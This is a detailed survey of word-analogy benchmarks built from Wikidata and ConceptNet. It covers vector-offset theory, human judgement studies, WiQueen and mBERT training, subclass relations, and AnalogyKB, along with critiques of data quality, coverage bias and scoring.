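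The model predicts almost no loss of accuracy, but Chiang and colleagues found a large loss for world capitals. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for an analogy's pairs to zero in a co-occurrence table from Wikipedia, accuracy barely fell. This removes less information than deleting sentences, because it keeps everything else those sentences contribute, such as "Madrid" appearing near "capital".

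Another likely reason is that some attributes belong to very few words. In the simplest version of the model, every attribute splits the vocabulary in half, so each one has plenty of evidence. Being Omani is an attribute of "Muscat", "Oman" and not much else, so losing the sentences that contain both words would remove much of the evidence for it. This would fit the results, since the capitals of well-known countries lost 15% of their accuracy, compared with 34% for the longer list. Korchinski and colleagues call the model a great simplification and note that it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank".

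*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the theory to attributes that vary continuously. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper proves that this regularity arranges the months in a circle in the vector space. The circle still appears in vectors with a moderate number of dimensions even when no sentence in the training text mentions two months. The theory also covers places, and a simple linear formula can recover a place's coordinates from its vector. "Madrid" and "Spain" might therefore match partly because they are in the same part of the map rather than because Madrid is the capital.

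A correct answer by vector offset is thus weak evidence that the model's training text stated the fact. A vector that marks Madrid as both Spanish and a seat of government arguably still contains the fact, since people also work out facts they have never read. But only items that ask for the capital require both pieces of information, and on those items the vectors shifted towards Barcelona without the sentences that stated the fact directly. Inferring a capital from its general features is also risky, because cities like Sydney and Istanbul have most of those features without being capitals.

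Direct statements may matter more in larger language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear representations of a factual relation are much more likely to form when its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text.

### How well offsets match human judgement

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram in 1973 as a theory of how people complete analogies, and found that it worked well for a small set of animal names. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), tested it on a much wider range of words. They collected about 30 answers to each of several hundred items, such as "wrench is to toolbox as goldfish is to ?". For each item, they ranked millions of words by closeness to b − a + c and separately by similarity to c alone, then checked where people's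 answers came in each ranking.

Similarity to c predicted people's answers slightly better, even though it ignores the first pair. When the two rules ranked an answer differently, similarity ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec vectors and 57% of the time with GloVe. For the most common answer to each item, the rules did about equally well. Peterson and colleagues suggest that people who feel rushed or confused may fall back on similarity because it is easier to judge.

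They therefore also asked people to rate directly how similar two relations were. Offsets matched these ratings well for some relations, such as worker and tool (farmer and tractor), but poorly for synonyms and opposites. The ratings also depended on the order of the pairs. When "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", the average rating was 4.76 out of 7, but in the opposite order it was 2.36. The cosine between two offsets cannot reproduce this difference, because it is the same in either order.

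The likely explanation is that two words can be related in several ways, and the pair people see first affects which relation they notice. Someone who starts with "angry : smile" may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and that an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Someone who starts with "exhausted : run" may think that running makes people exhausted. A static embedding has one offset for each pair, so that offset has to represent all of these relations. Factual pairs such as Paris and France have the same problem.

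Liu and colleagues considered a different explanation for these results, that people may recognise a good analogy without being good at producing one. They compared language models with people, using the items and human answers that Peterson and colleagues had collected. Each model gave 40 answers to every item, and 390 people rated completed analogies, with human and model answers mixed together.

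The models' answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, but for both groups, similarity to c described the full range of answers better than the parallelogram. The offset was more useful for predicting the ratings, where greater similarity to c did not help. But the correlation between fit and rating was only 0.16 or 0.19, depending on how the researchers measured fit.

The models' small lead in the ratings came mostly from the weaker human answers. The most frequent answer to an item made up 85% of the models' responses on average, but only 64% of people's, and many of the less common human answers were poor. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model beat people overall, and two (Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B) did slightly worse. How closely an answer fit the parallelogram still helped predict which one raters preferred.

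Nearly all of these items use everyday relations, such as flower and tulip or siren and danger, rather than facts from Wikidata. A few do depend on facts. When Peterson and colleagues collected their data, people completed "Everest is to mountain as Charles is to ?" with "prince", but Liu and colleagues point out that the answer should now be "king".

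## WiQueen: 78,000 analogies in 11 languages taken from Wikidata

The Google set and BATS are both in English, and translating them is difficult. When Abdou, Kulmizev and Ravishankar (2018) translated the Google set's capitals automatically, the words came out in mismatched grammatical cases. One Russian item in effect read "Tokyo is to Japan as in Paris is to France". For their own benchmark, *MGAD*, they avoided translation by generating 95,000 items directly from grammatically analysed text in Arabic, Hindi and Russian. These items cover only grammar, such as singular and plural, so solving them takes no knowledge of the world.

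Ulčar, Vaik and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual Culture-Independent Word Analogy Datasets*, wrote word pairs by hand in Slovene and translated them into eight other languages, including English, Finnish and Russian. Each language has between 18,000 and 20,200 items on up to 15 relations, five of them semantic. With fastText vectors, the offset rule completed 95% of the capital items in English but only 28% in Slovene. Part of this gap has little to do with capitals, because "Norveška", the Slovene name for Norway, is also a form of the adjective "Norwegian". The offset from "Oslo" to "Norveška" can therefore lead from "Canberra" to "Avstralska" (Australian) instead of "Avstralija" (Australia). The items also differ somewhat between languages, because the translators allowed only single words and had to replace some pairs. They also replaced pairs whose names coincide, such as Algeria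 and Algiers, which are both "Alžyras" in Lithuanian.

Wikidata avoids both problems because it has names of any length and uses the same identifier for an item in every language. In *Analogy Training Multilingual Encoders*, Garneau, Hartmann and colleagues (2021) used it to produce 78,000 analogies, each in Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. They named the set WiQueen, after Wikidata and the analogy about kings and queens. They first used WiQueen to test multilingual BERT (mBERT), a single BERT model trained on text in many languages, and then trained the model on it.

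### From triples to items

The construction has six steps, shown here with two Chinese cities and their provinces:

1. Keep only the entities that Wikidata covers in all 11 languages. Hefei, Anhui, Guiyang and Guizhou all qualify.
2. Collect every pair of these entities that a property links. "Capital of" links Hefei to Anhui and Guiyang to Guizhou.
3. Look up the type of each entity under "instance of".
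4. Group the pairs that have the same property and the same two types. Both pairs here link a city to a province of China.
5. Sample two pairs from a group to make an item, "Hefei is to Anhui as Guiyang is to Guizhou".
6. Write out the item in each of the 11 languages.

Matching the types in step 4 makes the relation more specific than the property alone. Wikidata uses "capital of" both for Paris and France and for Hefei and Anhui, so without this step an item could compare a country with a province. The matching also guarantees that the answer has the same type as its counterpart in the first pair. A solver that recognizes Hefei as a Chinese city can therefore ignore everything in the vocabulary that isn't one.

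### The subset in which every term is predictable

Two pairs can match in property and type and still make a poor item if the question has several correct answers when reversed. For example, "France is to Europe as Japan is to ?" has one answer, but "Europe is to France as Asia is to ?" has dozens. Garneau and colleagues therefore also provide a subset of 9,000 items in which any of the four terms should follow from the other three. They sampled these items only from groups in which every entity occurs exactly once. The continent group fails this condition because Europe occurs once for each European country. The group of Chinese provinces and their capitals meets it because each province has one capital and each capital belongs to one province.

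They call these relations "informative", a term from *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017), which used a stricter condition for analogies built from a medical database. In "apricot is to stone as trumpet is to ?", the intended answer is "mouthpiece", but "valves" fits just as well, because the part-whole relation is too vague to pick out one part. Newman-Griffis and colleagues concluded that one-to-one pairs were not enough to rule out such items, so they also reviewed the relations by hand and kept 25. WiQueen relies only on the uniqueness rule and the matching types to rule them out.

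Uniqueness also depends on which entities remain after the first step. A stadium with two resident teams would appear to have only one if Wikidata had no Finnish name for the other.

Garneau and colleagues count 143 relations, such as "owner of", 534 types of entity, such as football club and stadium, and 15,731 entities, such as Sunderland Football Club and the Stadium of Light. These counts probably describe the 9,000-item subset, because they are reported with a total of about 60,000 words per language, and 78,000 items with four names each would need at least 312,000. If so, each entity appears in only two or three items on average, while each pair in BATS appears in 98, so one unknown fact affects far fewer items in WiQueen.

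### Scoring names of several words

In WiQueen, the solver has to find the third term of each analogy. For example, given Hefei, Anhui and Guizhou, it has to return Guiyang. The target vector is Hefei − Anhui + Guizhou, and the score is precision at 1 (P@1).

Most of the names have more than one word, so the researchers average the vectors of the words. For fastText, the vector for "Stadium of Light" is the mean of the vectors for "stadium", "of" and "light". This mean doesn't depend on word order, and the vector for "light" comes mostly from text about lamps and sunshine. mBERT processes the whole name before the averaging, so its vector for "Light" can reflect the word "Stadium", but it gets the name without a surrounding sentence.

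The table shows the averages over the 11 languages.

| Model | P@1 | Correlation with graph distance |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| fastText, trained on analogies | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| mBERT | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| mBERT, trained on analogies | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| mBERT, trained with aliases and descriptions | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Even the untrained mBERT score is quite respectable for a method that doesn't put questions into words. It also varies little between languages, from 0.25 in Portuguese to 0.29 in English. One likely reason is that many names are the same in all 11 languages. For example, WiQueen includes "Amalie Arena" and "Minnesota Wild", which need no translation, so items like these are nearly identical in every version.

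### Accuracy and distance in the Wikidata graph

The last column of the table reports what Garneau and colleagues call global consistency. An encoder (a model that turns text into vectors) is globally consistent if it represents a relation equally well whether the entities are close together or far apart. Rogers and colleagues had found that the offset rule gets less accurate as the words in an item become less similar.

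To measure distance independently of the model they were testing, Garneau and colleagues used vectors for the Wikidata entities themselves. If v stands for the tested model's vectors, β for the Wikidata vectors and dist for cosine distance, then their measure is the correlation

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\Big(\mathrm{dist}(v_1 - v_2 + v_4,\; v_3),\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{dist}(\beta_1, \beta_2) + \mathrm{dist}(\beta_3, \beta_4)\big]\Big)$$

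ρ is the correlation between the target's distance from the right answer and the distance between the two members of each pair in the Wikidata graph. A high ρ means the model misses by more when the members of a pair are farther apart, so lower values are better.

The distance between two entities in the graph comes from learned vectors. Counting the links between them would be useless, because the two members of every pair come from a single triple and are always one link apart. TorchBigGraph's *Pre-trained embeddings* describes a version of the vectors trained on a Wikidata export from March 2019, with 200 numbers for each entity. Roughly, two entities are close if they have similar links to the rest of Wikidata.

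When Garneau and colleagues sorted the items by distance, mBERT's accuracy fell substantially from the closest pairs to the most distant in all 11 languages. English BERT and ELECTRA, which is trained differently, showed the same fall on BATS. So replacing static embeddings with larger models did not remove the problem that Rogers and colleagues had found. However, distance may partly reflect other differences between the items, such as the type of relation. Two albums by the same band are probably close in the graph, while a company and its headquarters may be far apart, and one relation could be harder than the other for reasons unrelated to distance.

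A low ρ by itself also doesn't show that a model is good. A model with random vectors would miss by about as much at every distance, so its ρ would be near zero and it would look perfectly consistent. Untrained mBERT and fastText have almost the same ρ, although mBERT gets more than twice as many items right.

### Training on the items

To train mBERT, Garneau and colleagues run the four names of an item through the model, compute the target from three of them, and adjust the model until the target is closer to the right answer than to any wrong one. For each item, the quantity they minimise is

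$$\max\big(\lVert v_a - v_3 \rVert - \lVert v_a - v_x \rVert + \varepsilon,\; 0\big), \qquad v_a = v_1 - v_2 + v_4$$

Here v₃ is the right answer, vₓ is the nearest wrong answer among the items processed together, and ε is a margin. Suppose the target lies 0.9 from Guiyang and 0.7 from Changsha, the capital of another province, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is then 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.3, and reaches zero only when Guiyang is closer than Changsha by at least 0.1. The model trains on all 11 languages at once.

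This procedure optimises almost exactly what P@1 measures, so P@1 was expected to rise, and it did in every language. The correlation with distance fell in every language, but only from 0.34 to 0.32 on average, so most of the dependence on distance remained after training. fastText needed a different procedure because its vectors are fixed, and its P@1 rose by only 0.025.

Garneau and colleagues thought that a model might struggle with names like Hefei without any context, so in a second version of the training they added the aliases and short descriptions from Wikidata. Hefei comes with the older names "Luzhou" and "Hofei" and the description "capital of Anhui province, China". Such descriptions can reveal the fact being tested, as in the one for Guiyang, "capital of Guizhou province, China". The researchers therefore masked the answer wherever it occurred in the text for the other three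 entities. They also masked the other three in the text for the answer, so that Guiyang was described as the capital of an unnamed province of China.

The masking removes the fact but leaves much of the relation. The descriptions of Hefei and Guiyang still begin with "capital of" and end with "province, China". A model can match these phrases and narrow the candidates to a couple of dozen cities without inferring anything from the first pair. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados recommend analogies because analogies don't name the relation, but WiQueen's descriptions often do.

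Masking might also miss some forms of a name. In Polish, Poland is "Polska" but the capital of Poland is "stolica Polski", so a search for "Polska" would miss "Polski". If this had leaked many answers, the descriptions should have helped most in languages whose nouns change form, such as Polish and Finnish. But they raised P@1 by only 0.004 in Polish and 0.03 in Finnish, compared with 0.07 in English. Such leaks therefore probably explain little of the improvement. Still, untrained mBERT saw only the names, so the rise from 0.27 to 0.42 combines the effects of training and the extra text.

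### New facts or rearranged vectors?

The training could have raised the score by adding new facts to mBERT, or by moving the vectors so that arithmetic recovers facts the model already contained. In the second case, mBERT's original score of 0.27 underestimates the facts it already contained.

A model may learn some of the tested facts from the training items, because each item has two pairs and the same pair can occur in several items. Guiyang and Guizhou might appear with Hefei and Anhui in the training items and with another city and province in the test items. Dividing the items into training and test portions, as Garneau and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this unless the division also keeps each pair in only one portion.

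The data in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?* (Petersen and van der Plas, 2023) have a similar overlap. Petersen and van der Plas trained BERT on fewer than 5,000 analogies, half of them false, to make the offsets of the two pairs parallel in the true ones. The analogies came from school tests, science and common metaphors, and few depended on encyclopedic facts. BERT's accuracy at telling true analogies from false ones rose from 52%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. It rose from 52% to 82% on the science and metaphor items, where the same terms could appear in both training and test analogies, but only from 52% to 59% on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The two kinds of items differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that familiar terms account for part of what looks like a general skill.

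The best evidence for rearrangement in WiQueen is that the training also helped with a different task, dictionary induction. The model gets an English word and must find its translation by searching for the nearest vectors among 200,000 words of another language. Garneau and colleagues counted a success if the right word was among the ten nearest. Averaged over the ten other languages, the success rate rose from 13% to 27%. No WiQueen item pairs a word with its translation, and facts such as who plays in which stadium don't help translate a word, so the gain most likely comes from a change in the overall arrangement of the vectors.

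Training also made the vectors of different languages more similar in shape. Translation by nearest neighbour works best when the two shapes are the same, a property called isomorphism. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures the mismatch between them, fell from 0.66 to 0.48 after training, and to 0.46 with aliases and descriptions. The version with descriptions did best on analogies but gained less in dictionary induction, reaching only 21%. Garneau and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on context that a dictionary word on its own lacks.

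The effect on whole sentences was much smaller. On Tatoeba, a test of matching sentences with their translations in 36 languages, average accuracy rose from 37.5% to 38.4%, or 38.5% with descriptions. On BUCC2018, another test, the gain was about two points. Both averages include languages for which mBERT saw no analogies, such as Chinese and Russian, so the gains again fit a change in the shared space better than the learning of particular facts. The gains were uneven, and accuracy on Tatoeba fell slightly in Finnish after the plain training.

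A different kind of training can improve accuracy by rearranging a model's vectors, without adding any facts. *Fast, Effective, and Self-Supervised* (Liu, Vulić and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mirror-BERT, which trains a model on pairs of identical strings. Small random changes in processing give the two copies slightly different vectors, and the training pulls these together while pushing the vectors of different strings apart. Training takes less than a minute. Accuracy on a similar dictionary task rose from 8% to 37%, although the model had seen no translations, analogies or other outside information.

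The researchers then replaced the real words with random strings of letters and digits. The correlation between BERT's word similarities and human ratings still rose from 0.27 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 after training on real words. They attribute much of this to the training pushing BERT's vectors apart, which makes the existing differences between them easier to detect. Before the training, the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity.

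The training on WiQueen also pushes wrong answers away, so some of its effect may well come about in the same way. One could measure how much by training mBERT on the same names with the pairs shuffled, so that Guiyang went with Anhui, and then testing it on the true items. Any improvement would have to come from something other than the facts. Until someone separates the two effects, the trained scores of 0.38 and 0.42 are not good estimates of what mBERT had encoded before training. Still, the improvement suggests that failing an item before training is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact, as the LRCos results had already suggested for static embeddings.

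### Entities known in 11 European languages

Requiring every entity to appear in all 11 languages makes the versions comparable, but it also favours famous entities and those of interest to Europeans. The 11 languages are those that the researchers' search software had already indexed, and all of them use the Latin alphabet. The researchers left out Norwegian because its entities overlapped too little with those of the others. If even Norwegian has too little overlap, the requirement must exclude a great many entities, and the ones that remain are probably mentioned more often than most in the text that models learn from. A score on WiQueen therefore probably overstates how well a model would do on Wikidata's facts in general.

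*SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much such a filter can remove. It describes a set of true and false statements built from Wikidata in eight languages, including Korean and Japanese. Requiring a label in every language for the subject, property and object reduced 788 million triples to 2.1 million, about 0.3%. Adding less common languages would leave fewer still. *In Data or Invisible* (Mbengue, 2026) shows that a small number of languages dominate Wikidata and that most of the world's written languages have little or no presence there.

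A test limited to European languages can also miss large failures. Park and colleagues asked a small Llama 3.1 model whether each statement was true. It accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German. When they replaced the object of each statement with a plausible wrong one, the model rejected 58% of the false statements in German but only 30% in Korean, so it was calling most Korean statements true whether or not they were. Mistral Nemo also did much worse in Korean and Japanese than in the European languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models did not.

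Analogies written separately for each language can show larger gaps. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tests reasoning about proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, using questions developed with native speakers rather than translated from English. The accuracy of 14 open-weight models was 12 to 52 points lower on these questions than on English proverbs. Some of this gap may come from harder questions, because the proverbs differ between languages. WiQueen avoids that problem because it uses the same entities in every language, but it therefore cannot include a place or person known only to speakers of one language.

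## How well Wikidata's relations suit analogy tests

Ilievski and colleagues looked at "subclass of", the Wikidata property that links red wine to wine, to find out whether a property stands for the same relation each time. WiQueen, published by Garneau and colleagues a year earlier, assumes that it does. Ilievski and colleagues overlooked WiQueen when they wrote that nobody had yet used Wikidata for analogies.

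They chose 20 pairs in which the name of the narrower class contains the name of the wider one, and labelled each pair by hand according to what makes the class narrower. A computer keyboard is a keyboard with a particular purpose, red wine is a wine with a particular property, and beach volleyball is volleyball in a particular place. The other labels were ownership, material, instance and time.

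The researchers then looked for information in Wikidata that a program could use to work out these labels. Only 4 of the 20 pairs had a qualifier, and those were little help. "Computer keyboard" had the qualifier "follows: mobile phone", which is hard to interpret. The other three used the qualifier "of", which accompanied a location in one case (the atmosphere of a star) and a property in another (electric charge). According to a March 2022 version of Wikidata's *of (P642)*, the English word "of" has many meanings, and editors should use something more specific because Wikidata is going to deprecate the qualifier.

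Other statements sometimes supply the missing information, such as that red wine has the colour red or that a computer keyboard is part of a computer. But editors add such statements inconsistently, and the classes directly under "science" include natural science, modern science and science in Ivano-Frankivsk, a Ukrainian city.

Broad properties cause the most trouble. Wiland and colleagues left "country" out of BEAR because it links events, ships, websites and many other things to a country. In the medical database that Newman-Griffis and colleagues used, one relation meant only "related in some way" and produced "socks are to stockings as Finns are to the Finnish language". Matching entity types, as WiQueen does, would separate ships from websites, but it might not separate red wine from Polish wine, since both are kinds of wine, one defined by colour and the other by origin.

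The same relation can also appear under two properties. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 300 weekly copies of the database. Editors had removed or replaced about 935,000 "subclass of" links, and 444,000 of these had become "instance of" links. Chemical Markup Language, for instance, went from being a subclass of markup language to an instance of one. The test items a program generates therefore depend partly on which week's copy it uses.

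### 200 items checked by hand

Ilievski and colleagues next wrote 200 items, half of them analogies and half not. Each item combines two "subclass of" pairs, and the solver has to judge whether the two subclasses are narrower than their parent classes in the same way. Because every pair uses the same property, a program that checked only the property would accept all 200 items. "Carbon fibres are to fibre as iron wire is to wire" is an analogy because both pairs concern material. "Mammal tooth is to tooth as slang dictionary is to dictionary" is not, although both halves are true.

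For GloVe and word2vec, the researchers computed the cosine between the two offsets and counted the item as an analogy if the cosine exceeded a threshold. For BERT, they compared two sentences, each giving a narrower class's name and Wikidata description. They also trained a classifier on BERT's output.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 72% |
| word2vec | 74% |
| BERT | 77.5% |
| Classifier trained on BERT | 81.5% |

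Guessing would score 50%. The researchers tried a range of thresholds on these same 200 items and reported each model's best result, so the scores are probably a little too high. The differences between models are also small. Word2vec beat GloVe by four items, and BERT beat word2vec by seven.

A model could get many of these items right by detecting a shared topic, because the false items came from random pairs. In a quarter of the true items, both pairs had the same wider class, as with computer science and food science. In another half, the wider classes had a common parent, as with golf and tennis. Similarities were highest for items with the same wider class and fell as the classes grew more distant. In a plot of the trained model's vectors, most of the seven kinds of subclass did not form separate groups. The accuracy therefore isn't good evidence that the models recognised the relation.

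The labels are also loose. "Property" covers 53 of the 100 true items, including "fairy tale is to tale as Protestant cathedral is to cathedral", which many people would probably not accept as an analogy.

### Four filters for choosing classes

Checking items by hand took a lot of work, so Ilievski and colleagues proposed four measures to help a program find suitable classes. Suppose Wikidata listed 10,000 buildings, including 4,000 houses, 3,000 office buildings and 2,000 churches, and 500 of the houses were also office buildings. The table applies the measures to houses.

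| Measure | Calculation | Cut-off | What it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance count | 4,000 | above 1,000 | obscure classes, such as butter mills |
| Reduction ratio | 1 − 4,000/10,000 = 0.6 | below 0.85 | classes that make up a tiny part of the wider class |
| Class overlap | 500/(4,000 + 3,000 − 500) = 0.08 | below 0.5 | classes that share most of their members with their largest sibling |
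| Entropy | 1.51 | above 1 | wider classes that consist almost entirely of one subclass |

Entropy measures how evenly the wider class divides into narrower ones. If p is the share of buildings in each subclass, then

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p = -(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.51$$

The paper prints a product instead of this sum, which must be a mistake, because no term −p log₂ p is larger than 0.54 and a product of them could never exceed the cut-off of 1.

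Houses pass all four filters, but the filters only count members. None checks whether a property means the same thing in both pairs. One of Ilievski and colleagues' own examples matches the painting *The Bohemian* with the film *Amélie* because both are linked to Paris, but the painting depicts Paris and the film is set there. Another matches two buildings by Frank Lloyd Wright, Fallingwater and Unity Temple. "Fallingwater is to Frank Lloyd Wright as Unity Temple is to ?" would be a poor test item because the answer is in the question. The researchers do not report how many of the pairs that pass are good analogies, so someone would still have to check them.

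### Relations with several right answers

"Shares a border with" has a clear meaning, but "Spain is to Portugal as Germany is to ?" has nine right answers. LAMA's fill-in-the-blank version of this question accepted only Poland, as Wiland and colleagues point out. Multiple-choice questions can have the same problem. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) excludes relations that are too broad, partly because a right answer could end up among the options meant to be wrong, such as "Germany" for "G20 consists of".

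When a question has several right answers, some researchers keep only one. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) picks one at random, which is reasonable for studying how many facts a model can memorise. In a test of what a model already knows, keeping only one would cause other right answers to be marked wrong.

The better repair is to keep the full list, as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) does for questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year. About 16,000 of the 61,250 medical analogies that Newman-Griffis and colleagues built have several right answers. They accepted any of these, and also scored how high the model ranked all of them. If three right answers come first, fourth and fifth, the average precision is

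$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{4} + \tfrac{3}{5}\right) = 0.70$$

Each fraction is the share of correct answers among the candidates up to and including that point. Ordinary accuracy would give this model a full score for its first answer and ignore the other two.

Wikidata's lists are not always complete. Wiland and colleagues dropped "made from material" because Wikidata often names only an object's main materials. Shenoy and colleagues looked for missing facts by checking rules set by Wikidata's editors, such as that a marriage should appear on both spouses' pages. Millions of statements broke rules of this kind, though sometimes the existing statement may be wrong rather than the matching one missing. By contrast, fewer than 1% of statements broke the rules about which types of entity a property can link.

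This suggests that matching types is safer than relying on uniqueness. WiQueen's 9,000-item subset requires every entity in a group to occur only once, but a relation can meet that condition because nobody has entered a second answer in Wikidata.

### Facts that change

*ANALOGYKB* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger collection of analogies, built partly from Wikidata. A figure in the May 2024 version of the paper gives the examples "Elon Musk : Twitter" under "CEO" and "Rishi Sunak : UK" under "head of state". The first pair was already out of date, because Musk had handed over the job in June 2023 and Twitter had changed its name to X a month later. Sunak was prime minister until July 2024, but the king was head of state, so the second pair was wrong even while Sunak held office.

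If a test pairs a job with someone who no longer holds it, the test marks a model wrong for naming the current holder. Wiland and colleagues excluded relations likely to change, such as a person's place of residence, because these relations favour models whose training text dates from the same period as the test. Analogy tests usually combine each pair with many others, so one outdated pair spoils many items.

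When editors have entered dates for jobs and offices, a test builder can drop posts that have ended or put the year in the question. But many statements have no dates. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, found that only about 20% of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements had any qualifier in January 2025. Qualifiers that limit when, where or to what a statement applies made up less than a tenth of all qualifier uses.

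A missing date is also ambiguous. The Eiffel Tower's three floors need no date because the number has not changed, but the Aletsch Glacier's thickness of 900 metres may be true only for now. A benchmark builder also cannot rely on editors to mark old facts as deprecated. Editors deprecated the claim that Pluto is a planet, but about 90% of the 10 million deprecated statements that Shenoy and colleagues found used only five properties, most of them astronomical measurements.

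Relations that don't change, such as place of birth, are safer choices. *MuLan* (2024) sorts 35 Wikidata relations into 12 that are fixed and have one answer, 10 that are fixed and have several, and 13 that change. Only the first group, about a third of the total, suits a test with one permanent right answer.

### Uneven coverage

Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed the entries for 6.5 million people. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements but have 14% of the world's population. Just over half of the analogy questions built from randomly drawn citizenship statements would therefore be about people from these regions. Around 62% of the people had no citizenship statement, and 64% had no birthplace listed.

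Entries also differ in how much they contain. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western ones, and Western artworks nine times as many. A program that samples statements rather than people would pick Western artists even more often.

The language of a test also affects how many people it can include. Every person in Kronk's data had a name in English, but only 68% had one in German, 18% in Hindi and 5% in Swahili. To include the others, the test's builder would have to supply the missing names.

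Aliases, which let a test accept "Hofei" for "Hefei", were rarer. Kronk found them for 42% of people in English and 8% in Mandarin. Some people have no other name to list, but a Mandarin test would probably still reject more valid answers than an English one. Strict name matching can lower English scores too, and *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) suggests it as one reason the models it tested had low accuracy. Aliases don't help when a question has several different right answers, such as Denmark and Poland.

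Without a filter for fame, a test can fill up with entities that hardly anyone writes about. LAMA's questions about continents included Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, both near Antarctica. Wiland and colleagues removed entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, and Yuan and colleagues ranked their Wikidata pairs by page views. These choices make the questions fairer, but the score then mostly reflects knowledge of well-known things. Wiland and colleagues acknowledge that their test probably still favours models trained on Wikipedia.

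A benchmark builder who wants to measure the effect of fame could instead sample equally from several levels of page views and report a separate score for each level. The same approach would work for regions, as long as Wikidata has enough facts about each one.

Strict filtering also leaves a much narrower test. Wiland and colleagues kept 78 of 234 relations, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues kept 25 of 721. Filtering is most likely to keep relations like "capital of", which have one stable and well-documented answer, but on BATS, scores on capitals predicted scores on other facts poorly.

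## AnalogyKB: a million word pairs from Wikidata and ConceptNet

Yuan and colleagues built AnalogyKB mainly to train language models on analogies. Most existing collections had only hundreds or thousands of examples, too few for training, though WiQueen had 78,000. AnalogyKB also includes looser analogies, in which the two word pairs come from different but similar relations.

AnalogyKB takes its word pairs from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, which covers everyday knowledge such as which words are opposites. Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 5 million Wikidata entities, which gave them 20 million pairs under 813 properties. They took another 100,000 pairs under 27 relations from ConceptNet.

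Any two pairs under the same relation make a direct analogy, such as "up is to down as high is to low". Yuan and colleagues ranked the Wikidata pairs by page views and the ConceptNet pairs by the weight ConceptNet gives each link. Of the 20 million Wikidata pairs, only 563,024, presumably the most viewed, appear under single properties in the finished database.

Yuan and colleagues released lists of word pairs, which users combine into analogies themselves. The Wikidata pairs alone could produce at least 389 million direct analogies.

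### Analogies between two relations

"Tim Cook is to Apple as Joe Biden is to USA" combines two Wikidata properties, "chief executive officer" and "head of state". The analogy works because both describe heading an organisation. To find more such pairs, Yuan and colleagues started with all 840 relations from the two databases. These can form 352,380 pairs, far too many to check by hand, so they used an OpenAI model to turn each relation's name into a vector and kept the 20 relations nearest to each as candidates.

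InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, then picked the candidates that could form an analogy with each relation. It proposed 284 relation pairs, but only about a third were right. For example, it wrongly matched "chief executive officer" with "operator".

Two rules removed most of the mistakes. The first required InstructGPT's choices to be symmetric, so if it chose "head of state" for "chief executive officer", it also had to choose "chief executive officer" for "head of state". The second required InstructGPT to name a broader category covering both relations, such as "created by" for "written by" and "composed by". If it answered "None", the researchers dropped the pair.

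| Stage | Relation pairs left | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by InstructGPT | 284 | 97 |
| After the symmetry rule | 139 | 97 |
| After the shared-category rule | 103 | 97 |
| After review by two volunteers | 103 | 103 |

The rules removed 181 wrong pairs without losing any right ones. The volunteers could delete wrong pairs and add good ones that InstructGPT had not chosen, so they must have replaced six. However, the search compared each relation only with the 20 whose names were most similar, so it probably missed pairs of relations that work the same way in very different fields. The looser analogies in AnalogyKB are therefore still fairly close.

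### What the 97% accuracy covers

To check the result, two annotators judged 200 randomly chosen analogies of each type.

| Type of analogy | Source | Word pairs | Relations or relation pairs | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | ConceptNet | 75,019 | 27 | 98.5% |
| Direct | Wikidata | 563,024 | 813 | 98.0% |
| Looser | ConceptNet | 11,829 | 5 | 95.5% |
| Looser | Wikidata | 382,168 | 98 | 96.0% |
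| Total | | 1,032,040 | 943 | 97.0% |

The total of 943 relations includes 840 relations and the 103 relation pairs drawn from them. So the million word pairs probably include some duplicates, because a pair such as Tim Cook and Apple can count once under its own property and again under a relation pair.

The 98% accuracy for direct analogies from Wikidata seems hard to reconcile with Ilievski and colleagues' finding that one property can cover several relations, but Yuan and colleagues probably used a looser standard. They count "lion is to animal as apple is to fruit" as valid because a lion is an animal and an apple is a fruit. By that standard, sharing a property is nearly always enough. Ilievski and colleagues also asked whether the two narrower classes differ from their parent classes in the same way.

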